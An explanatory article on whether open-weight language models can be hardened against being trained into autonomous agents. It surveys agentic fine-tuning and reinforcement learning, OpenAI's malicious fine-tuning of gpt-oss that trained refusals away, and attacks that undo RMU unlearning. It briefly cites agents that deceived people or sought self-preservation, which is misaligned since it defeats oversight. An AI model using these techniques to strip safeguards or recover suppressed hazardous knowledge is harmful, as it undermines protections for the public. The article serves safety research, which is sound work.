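# Designing open-weight AI models that resist being trained into autonomous agents

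## How released weights become an agent, and what a safeguard must prevent

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, run and change. Some very strong models are now open-weight. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that ranked third overall with the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Other organisations can host and alter such a model, as Krywko noted in *China's open AI strategy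 is changing the race* (2026).

Developers also lose most of their control over a model once they publish its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Users can also turn off the filters on an open-weight model's inputs and outputs, and anyone can fine-tune the weights, which means training the finished model further on new material.

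A developer may release a model as a tool for answering questions, and someone else may then train it into an agent. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, seeing their results and continuing towards a goal over many steps. Can a developer build the model so that this further training fails, or costs too much to be worth doing?

The question matters most to people who want AI to remain a tool. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is a primary text for that view. It objects to the leading companies' pursuit of generalist agents, which plan and act on their own across almost every task a person can do. It traces the danger to current training methods, citing experiments in which agents deceived people or pursued goals that no operator had set, such as self-preservation. Its alternative is "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that would help human researchers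 and act as a guardrail against agents built by others. Open release is a difficulty for any such plan because the developer no longer controls whether the model stays non-agentic. Anyone who can pay for the training can turn it into an agent, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

### Answering and acting

Formally, an agent differs little from a question-answering model. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes an agent as a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, which is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to each possible next action $a_t$, given the history $h_t$ of its actions and observations so far. The environment carries out the action and returns an observation, which joins the history.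 A question-answering model is the special case with one observation (the question), one action (the answer) and no feedback.

Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the loop. It lists the available tools for the model, executes the model's tool calls and returns the results. The scaffold that Golubev and colleagues used for repairing software provides shell commands, a file editor, search utilities and a "submit" command that ends the attempt. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is its written record, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results.

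The first stage of conversion, adding a scaffold, takes little effort because it doesn't change the weights. With an older model, it also produces limited results. Golubev and colleagues put Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, into their scaffold and ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects in which a repair counts only if the project's tests pass. The model solved 11.4% of the issues, and its main problem was badly formatted commands. With ten tries per issue, it solved 31.0% at least once. Much of the skill was therefore already in the weights before anyone trained the model for it, so a defender can't assume that a model released as a chatbot has little ability to act as an agent.

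### Training on examples

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on examples of the outputs wanted. For agents the examples are trajectories. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the collection of trajectories. In words, it raises the probability that the model, in the situation the record describes, would do what the record shows. The sum runs over the model's own actions and leaves out the tools' replies, since the aim is to learn what to do and not to predict what a compiler will print.

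Golubev and colleagues generated the training trajectories with the same model they were training. They ran Qwen ten times on each of 7,249 programming tasks, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and trained Qwen on those for one epoch, leaving out turns with formatting errors. Its score rose from 11.4% to 20.5%.

A stronger model is a better source of trajectories. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected trajectories from two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the successful ones. It reports scores on SWE-bench Verified of 6.2% for the original model and 57.8% after SFT. The 6.2% was measured with a somewhat different scaffold, so training may not account for the entire increase, but it must account for most of it.

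This is also inexpensive. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) turned a 32-billion-parameter model into a coding agent by SFT alone for about $2,000, including data generation. The agent solved 49.5% to 54.2% of the same benchmark, depending on how much text it could process at once. They did not run tests to check their training examples. They had a teacher model change a codebase, describe the change, and then try to reproduce it from the description, and they kept trajectories according to how many lines of the two versions matched. They also published 200,000 trajectories, so anyone converting another model can skip the data generation.

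### Training on reward

SFT has a ceiling, because the student rarely gets much past its teacher. Reinforcement learning (RL) does without the teacher. The model tries tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The objective is to maximise the expected reward,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big],$$

with trajectories $\tau$ that the model itself produces. For software repair $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it does not. Tasks with success that a program can check suit the method best.

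A common way to do this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each task, the trainer samples $K$ attempts, scores them as $R_1, \dots, R_K$, and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma_R$ to avoid dividing by zero.) Every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage. Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, with a limit on how much credit one update can earn for moving any probability.

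If a model makes ten attempts at a task and two succeed, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure −0.5. If all ten fail or all ten succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. RL therefore needs a model that sometimes gets the task right and whose attempts differ, which is why the variety of its outputs, its entropy, matters so much here. Shen and colleagues report, from experience in the field, that improvement is slow or absent when the starting model is too weak.

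A safeguard need not block every RL update if it can keep the model's initial success rate near zero. But an attacker can first raise that rate with a little SFT. Golubev and colleagues did this before applying a refined version of GRPO, with ten attempts per task. RL raised their model's score from 20.5% to 35.7%, and a second round, with a longer context and twice as many turns allowed, raised it to 39.0%. On fresh tasks from May 2025, outside the training data, the full conversion raised the score from 14.5% to 35.0%, so memorised solutions cannot explain the gain.

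Song and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that drops the division by the standard deviation. RL raised their agent's score only from 57.8% to 61.4%, because imitation had already produced most of the gains. One project thus trained its agent mainly by reward and the other mainly by example, so a safeguard that blocks only one of these methods leaves the other available.

### What the attacker may do

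The developer can act only once, before release. The attacker can then study the safeguard and choose the data, training method and training length. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) formalizes this problem most clearly. It assumes that the attacker has full access to the weights, can change the architecture or loss function, and has suitable data, but can run only a limited number of training steps, too few to train a new model from scratch. The defender chooses a measure of harm $f$ and a threshold $\phi$. Resistance is strong if $f$ stays at or below $\phi$ however long the attacker trains, and weak if crossing $\phi$ is possible but takes more steps than the attacker can run.

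The definitions carry over easily if success at agentic tasks replaces harm. But the 2024 framework covers only SFT attacks and leaves RL to future work, and related experiments mostly concern harmful answers. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether a defence that passes such tests would also stop a chatbot from being trained into an agent.

Strong resistance to fine-tuning looks out of reach. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical goal is to make this sufficiently difficult. Developers of defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack these defences, even the best last for only around several hundred training steps, each of which usually uses a batch of examples. The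 team knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

A safeguard against conversion must keep the released model useful while ensuring that turning it into an agent still takes substantial resources. Usefulness includes ordinary performance and, ideally, the freedom to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. The 2024 framework treats that freedom as optional but warns that, without it, well-meaning users would feel pressure to remove the defence. The safeguard must also work against training data the developer has never seen. For example, hardening a model against training on software repair offers little protection if the model can still learn to operate a web browser as easily as before.

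The requirements conflict. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) tested a defence, BECON, for resistance to harmful fine-tuning, general ability and harmless trainability. BECON slowed the harmful training but did not prevent it, and stronger resistance clearly reduced overall performance. The conflict is likely to be worse for agentic skill, because buyers of a question-answering tool also want it to follow instructions, write code and read error messages, whereas a developer can leave toxic text out of a useful product.

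### What conversion really costs

An attacker who wants an agent has no particular reason to start from the protected model. For a given level of skill $s$, say a score on SWE-bench Verified, the real cost is

$$C(s) = \min\{\,C_{\text{protected}}(s),\; C_{\text{open}}(s),\; C_{\text{scratch}}(s)\,\},$$

the lowest of three prices: converting the protected model, converting the best unprotected open model, and training a new model from scratch. A safeguard raises only the first. Imagine a 32-billion-parameter model so well protected that bringing it to 50% would cost $200,000. Shen and colleagues got there for about $2,000 with an unprotected model of that size, so the attacker's cost is still $2,000 and the safeguard has added nothing.

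For many levels of skill, turning an open model into an agent now costs almost nothing, because the best open models are agents already. In February 2026, Song and colleagues listed MiniMax-M2.1, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as scoring between 73% and 74% on SWE-bench Verified, well above the 61.4% of the model they had converted themselves. Since then Moonshot has released Kimi K3 and, in November, the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open-source model in the world. A safeguard on a single model can therefore raise an attacker's costs mainly when that model is better than any available without one. It might also do so when the model is small, because a small model needs much less hardware to run than one with trillions of parameters.

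The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar comparison with what already exists. It uses the term "marginal risk" for the extent to which a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. It warns that small increases can add up, and the same is true of the cost measure. If every developer reasons that its own unprotected release makes no real difference, $C_{\text{open}}$ falls year after year, even though each developer is right about its own release.

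Researchers seldom state their results in money. They usually count training steps, which are a poor measure of cost. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Song and colleagues' entire SFT stage used about 60,000 training instances in batches of 256, or roughly 230 to 1,200 updates, depending on how one counts the five passes over the data. The best defences have failed within roughly that range, although each update on long trajectories takes far more computation than one on short harmful answers. An RL update takes more computation still. In the same project, each one required 128 complete rollouts, each with up to 150 turns and a time limit of ninety minutes.

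## What agentic training changes: OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used RL to train the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, in biology and cybersecurity. In both fields, the model worked with tools over many steps, so the runs were agentic training as well as safety tests.

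OpenAI's researchers assumed a strong attacker who is skilled in machine learning, equipped for RL, able to collect specialist data, and able to spend millions of dollars on computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. Shen and colleagues' agent, by contrast, cost $2,000. OpenAI's researchers also used the RL software that the company uses to train its reasoning models, which few real attackers could match.

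OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests, so its researchers first added an RL stage that rewarded the model for complying with them. After mild tuning of the settings, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts was near 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to alternate between reasoning, web browsing and reading the results. Its scores rose substantially on many biology benchmarks, even though the company had filtered hazardous biology text out of the pretraining data. The scores rose partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, "High"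 means giving novices real help towards a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. On four outside tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the model a terminal and a browser and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. Scores on the professional-level challenges, which the researchers held out for the final test, rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where an intruder has to chain several steps together, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. The team also tried SFT on successful attempts by an internal precursor of o3, and a scaffold in which the model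 picked the best of several actions at each step. No additional method raised scores by more than four percentage points.

### Why the cybersecurity run gained so little

Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither helps with capture-the-flag challenges. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests. After training, it didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of the remaining failures were general ones, in which the model wasted time on slow commands, made errors in its tool calls, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agentic skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training on security tasks added little.

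The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had no version of gpt-oss without the earlier agent training to test it on. OpenAI also describes its training data as small and its scaffolds as simple. The run measured what more agentic training adds to a model that has already had a lot of it, whereas a model released only to answer questions would start with little or none.

The study has a similar gap in AI self-improvement, the third danger category OpenAI tracks and the one closest to general autonomy. OpenAI tests this category with software engineering and research tasks, but the researchers did no malicious fine-tuning for it. They reasoned that gpt-oss had already been trained on many such tasks and had little hidden skill left to draw out. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR's brief excluded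 actors with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on.

A model without agent training could gain a lot from it. Golubev et al. and Song et al. converted older Qwen models into agents and more than tripled their scores on SWE-bench Verified. *SETA* (2026) shows how the starting point affects the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of realistic command-line tasks. RL in the project's training environments raised Qwen3-8B from 3.6% to 12%. The much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had five tries per task, rose only from 54% to 58%.

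A model that starts with a good score can still improve a lot, though. The model in *T1* (2026) began at 43.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. SFT added 5.6 points and RL another 14.6. OpenAI's small cybersecurity gain may therefore be due as much to the 264 challenges it used, or to how thorough its earlier RL was, as to any general limit.

A model that has never seen agent data would probably gain a lot from agentic training but still finish behind one that has. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares base models pretrained with and without records of tool use. After the same initial agentic training, the model that had seen such records learned more stably under RL and reached a higher level. But an attacker doesn't need a model that a developer has trained for chat. *GAMEGO* (2026) describes SFT on a raw base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with trajectories of agents building video games. In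 blind comparisons of playable games, human judges preferred the model trained for two passes over this data to the official post-trained version, with a score of 0.664.

### How harmless training wears refusals away

OpenAI removed refusals on purpose, but agentic training can also remove them unintentionally. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on records of harmless web and coding tasks, then asked the agents to do harmful things. After fine-tuning on the web tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed 22.4% of ordinary web tasks, up from 2.4%. It also completed 61.9% of the harmful ones, up from 23.8%, and refused 7.9% of them, down from 31.8%.

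Harmful completions are an ambiguous measure because a more capable agent completes more tasks of every kind. Refusals are a clearer sign of reluctance, and they changed less uniformly. In coding, refusals fell after training in all five models, two of them closed. They fell from 19.9% to 3.2% in Gemini 2.0 Flash but only from 40.1% to 37.0% in GPT-4o mini. On web tasks, refusals rose in two models, from 3.2% to 4.8% in GLM-4-9B and from 3.2% to 12.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, although harmful completions doubled in GLM-4-9B and quadrupled in Qwen2.5-7B.

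Whether the model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. All of Llama's refusals on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". After agentic training, the model strongly favoured opening words that start carrying out the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced each answer to begin with "I can't", the agent refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had a language model search for better opening phrases, which restored many refusals with little loss of ability. This fix suits a company that runs its own agent, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the phrase out.

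A developer might instead train a model to decline all agentic work. Hahm and colleagues did not test this, but that training should be even easier to undo than refusal of harmful requests. Their training data usually weakened refusal of harmful requests even though it contained none. Every trajectory in an agentic dataset, by contrast, is a direct example of the work the model was trained to decline.

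### Can a developer mark off agentic skill?

A more durable barrier would limit what the model can do as well as which requests it complies with. To build one, the developer needs a restricted domain, a set of tasks or data that the model is not supposed to learn. Agentic skill is hard to restrict this way because it combines the abilities to follow instructions, write code, format tool calls, recover from errors and manage time.

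A useful question-answering tool needs the first two but can do without tool calls. Removing the ability to make tool calls would be a weak barrier, though, since one model that lost it by accident regained it after little training. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers trained on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, found that it had almost stopped producing valid tool calls. Its accuracy on a standard test was 4.6%, against 89.4% for Qwen3-32B. After they fine-tuned it on 100 trajectories in which a model looks up theorems with a search tool, its accuracy rose to 83.8%, even though the test used other tools, such as weather services and databases, and a different call format. Judging by the batch size and the number of passes over the data, the fine-tuning took between about 50 and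 130 updates.

The recovered model called tools too often. When no available tool was suitable, it correctly called none 21.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for Qwen3-32B. This flaw would inconvenience an attacker but not stop one. The original Qwen3-32B could already call tools, so the case shows only that heavy training on something else can hide the skill without removing it. A model that had never learned to call tools might need far more than 100 examples.

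Recovering from errors and persisting through a long task look like better candidates for a restricted domain, because agentic RL seems to improve them most. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, put Qwen3-4B and its RL-trained version in identical situations partway through a task and scored their next actions. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a navigation game. When they inserted a mistake just before the action, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the trained version went on to finish the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original.

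A chatbot needs these skills less than an agent does, because its user can spot errors, report them and decide when to stop. But a good coding assistant needs much the same ability to work out what went wrong from an error message. There may also be no separate body of knowledge to remove. Zhu and colleagues found that the original model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own. The two models differed greatly only over whole trajectories, because small differences multiply. If training makes a model 20% more likely to take each of 100 correct steps, it becomes $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, times more likely to take all of them. A developer trying to delete persistence would have to find and remove a slight bias in a great many ordinary choices.

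Time management is perhaps the agentic skill a chatbot can most easily do without, but it is also easy to teach. During RL, Zhu and colleagues told the model how many turns it had left and varied the limit from task to task. When later given a quarter of the usual turns, models trained this way scored 7.5 points higher on average than models trained with ordinary RL.

### Creating a capability or drawing it out

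Researchers disagreed during 2026 about whether agentic training creates capabilities or draws out existing ones. If it mostly draws them out, a developer defending against it has to remove those capabilities from the weights before release, but if it creates them, the developer has to make the model hard to train further.

To test whether RL gives a model new abilities, researchers usually give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Earlier studies found that on mathematics problems, the original model catches up as $k$ grows, which suggests that RL only made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve.

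Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. RL on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible trained model is

$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R$ is the reward. Training multiplies probabilities that already exist. Suppose a correct response is 1,000 times rarer than a wrong one and earns one more point of reward. It becomes the likelier of the two once $\beta$ falls below about 0.145. On a benchmark this looks like a new ability, although the original model would have found the answer with enough tries. If the response starts with a probability of zero,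 no reward can raise it.

Li and Liu place multi-step tool use near the boundary. A long attempt may have to pass through many unlikely intermediate states, and ordinary sampling rarely gets through them all. Search, feedback from tools, or rewards for partial progress can help. A gain that depends on these methods is closer to creation.

Some experiments with agents point that way. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 questions at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 81. SFT on the same 200 training problems lowered the number to 73. The gain from RL was small, and Zhai and colleagues concluded that RL had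 mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already used. The effect was larger in *KARL* (2026), where GLM 4.5 Air, after three rounds of RL, did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on the state of the model before training. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, then set problems that required both. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts per problem. RL left two of them at zero, as expected from the GRPO formula when every attempt in a group fails. The third, Gemma-3-1B, had solved six of 2,000 training problems before RL, with 64 attempts at each, and RL raised its success rate to 47.6%.

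A hundred worked examples of combined problems were enough for RL to work on the other two, raising their success rates to 45.2% and 31.1%. For models that lacked one of the operations, a hundred examples followed by RL achieved nothing, but three hundred led to success rates of 17% to 40%. These are toy tasks, and the models have fewer than two billion parameters, but the results suggest that an attacker needs more training to restore a missing component skill than to combine skills the model already has. Removing component skills is hard to apply to agents, because a useful tool needs most of them.

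### Agents ready to download

An attacker who wants a modest agent can download one instead of converting a chatbot. In June 2026, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Tmax, a family of open agents for command-line work. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies its training recipe to models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the 9-billion-parameter model scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *ReTerm* (2026) lists two larger open agents on the same benchmark, Terminal-World-32B at 31.5% and Nemotron-Terminal-32B at 25.1%. A safeguard on a small chatbot therefore does nothing to hinder an attacker who needs only that level of skill.

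Ivison and colleagues also published their data and training code, and by September *T1* was using the TMax-15k task set for RL. Such releases make it easier to convert other models, including protected ones.

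## Removing knowledge after training: RMU and its reversal

A developer who wants to release a chatbot without an agent's skills could try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills. Researchers have mostly tried this on hazardous facts. A leading method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with a test of hazardous knowledge.

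The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover precursors to the most dangerous knowledge and topics closely related to it, so the team could publish them.

### How RMU works

At each of its layers, a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token it reads. These are its activations, and each layer works on what the layers before it produced. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text turns the activations at one chosen layer into a meaningless signal. It minimises

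$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\Big],$$

where $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in the model being trained and $h_0(t)$ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original. The first term covers the forget data $D_f$. It pushes activations towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, and $c$ sets the distance. The second term covers the retain data $D_r$ and holds activations where they were, with $\alpha$ setting its weight. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Later layers keep their weights but can no longer make sense of what reaches them.

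For biology, the forget data were research papers on the hazardous topics and the retain data were Wikipedia articles. The training data did not include the test questions. RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a general test in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three older unlearning methods left the biology score between 43.8% and 59.5% and lowered the MMLU score by 6.9 to 17.4 points. But RMU damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects, including introductory virology and computer security.

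The hazardous knowledge also seemed hard to recover. Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to predict the answer from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for adversarial prompts against an earlier version of the method. The search succeeded against the unprotected model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

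But Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that stay on a company's servers. When they took a model unlearned with the earlier version and fine-tuned it on cybersecurity texts, its score recovered. Short fine-tuning runs that bring back what unlearning suppressed are called relearning attacks, and Li and colleagues left them as an open problem for open-weight models.

### How little training it takes

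If an attacker trains a model on the forbidden material, a high score afterwards may only mean that the training taught it the answers. To rule this out, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten samples of general biology, chosen not to overlap with the hazardous topics. They made three passes with one sample per update, for thirty updates in total. The hazardous-biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original model's 64.4%, and general ability barely changed. Training on a thousand such samples completed the recovery.

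The same attack raised the score from 27.9% to 57.0% on a model that had learned to refuse the hazardous questions through ordinary safety training. RMU therefore gave no more protection against this attacker than refusal training did.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made the question of what remains precise. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer, the weights should look the same whichever year is true. Formally, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, and the answer $Y$ is zero:

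$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an attack. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any accuracy above chance on that fifth must come from information that survived in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for RMU and two other methods, at settings that kept the damage to other knowledge small. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered the unlearned years.

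Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts they had added by fine-tuning, which were the birthdays of invented people. RMU again failed to remove these facts, but less than 35% of the accuracy returned with the other two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to undo.

The weakness extends well beyond RMU. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. One of the methods, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains a model to write about a topic as a novice would. Another, RepNoise, is designed to resist fine-tuning by adding noise to the model's internal representations of harmful material.

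The original model scored 70% on hazardous biology. Adversarial prompts raised the RMU model's score only from 26% to 34%, but the best attack on its weights or activations raised it to 57%. The corresponding attacks raised ELM's score from 24% to 71% and RepNoise's from 29% to 65%. The fine-tuning attacks all used at most 16 updates and 128 examples. A single update on 64 examples added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated attackers, largely resisted the attacks, but the TAR models in this study had difficulty producing fluent text.

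Some of these runs used papers on the forbidden topics, so they can't distinguish recovering removed knowledge from learning it anew as cleanly as Deeb and Roger's test does. They do show how little training the attack needs, and more recent measurements show the same. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. The table gives the average number of updates and, in brackets, the final score on hazardous biology.

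| Method | Score before attack | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 23 (62.1%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |

At every learning rate but the lowest, 20 to 40 updates bring all three methods above 60%. At the lowest, RMU and RepNoise are still below 60% after 510 updates. A developer who tested only that rate would conclude that the safeguard works, but an attacker can try a higher one. Deeb and Roger had already searched widely over learning rates and training lengths with RepNoise, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

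### Recovery without any training

The clearest evidence that the knowledge is still there comes from attacks that don't train the model, since they can only uncover what the weights already hold. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and RMU models on hazardous questions and took the average difference at each layer. When they removed that direction from the RMU model's activations as it ran, its score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original's. Deleting the 0.9% of weights most responsible for the suppression brought the score to 54.0%.

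A user can reverse unlearning by accident by quantizing the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. People routinely do this to run models on cheaper hardware. According to *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), models quantized to 4 bits tend to recover the forgotten knowledge, while those quantized to 8 bits behave much like the full-precision unlearned model.

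Rounding explains the difference. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values and an 8-bit number has 256. Suppose the 4-bit values lie 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so the change is lost. At 8 bits the values lie about 0.006 apart, so the change survives. The attack therefore works best on unlearning that moves the weights little, which is also the kind that does the least harm to the rest of the model.

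### Why the knowledge survives

RMU changes how three layers respond to hazardous text and leaves all later layers unchanged. Łucki and colleagues describe the result as a kind of switch that, once a hazardous term appears, distorts the model's activations for every token that follows. Fine-tuning on a little ordinary biology text disables the switch and restores all the suppressed knowledge together, including facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, which is far faster than relearning each fact separately.

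In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai also removed a direction from the activations, using a simpler procedure than Łucki and colleagues. The model wrote coherently again and recovered much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. They infer that RMU works mostly by adding junk to the activations, but that a deeper effect keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is removed. Łucki and colleagues' layer-by-layer version overcame that effect too.

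*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a geometric explanation for why RMU is easy to reverse. A model's activations vary widely along a few principal directions and only slightly along the many others, called minor components. RMU's training signal, which is proportional to $h - c\,\mathbf{u}$, lies largely along the principal directions, where changes are easy to reverse. The paper proposes replacing $h$ in the forget term with its projection onto the minor components, where later training is less likely to undo the unlearning.

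Negative preference optimization (NPO), which directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, is another candidate for deeper removal. It resisted Łucki and colleagues' attacks better than RMU did, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, however, NPO failed after roughly 40 to 70 updates at all but the lowest learning rate.

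### Facts that return through tools

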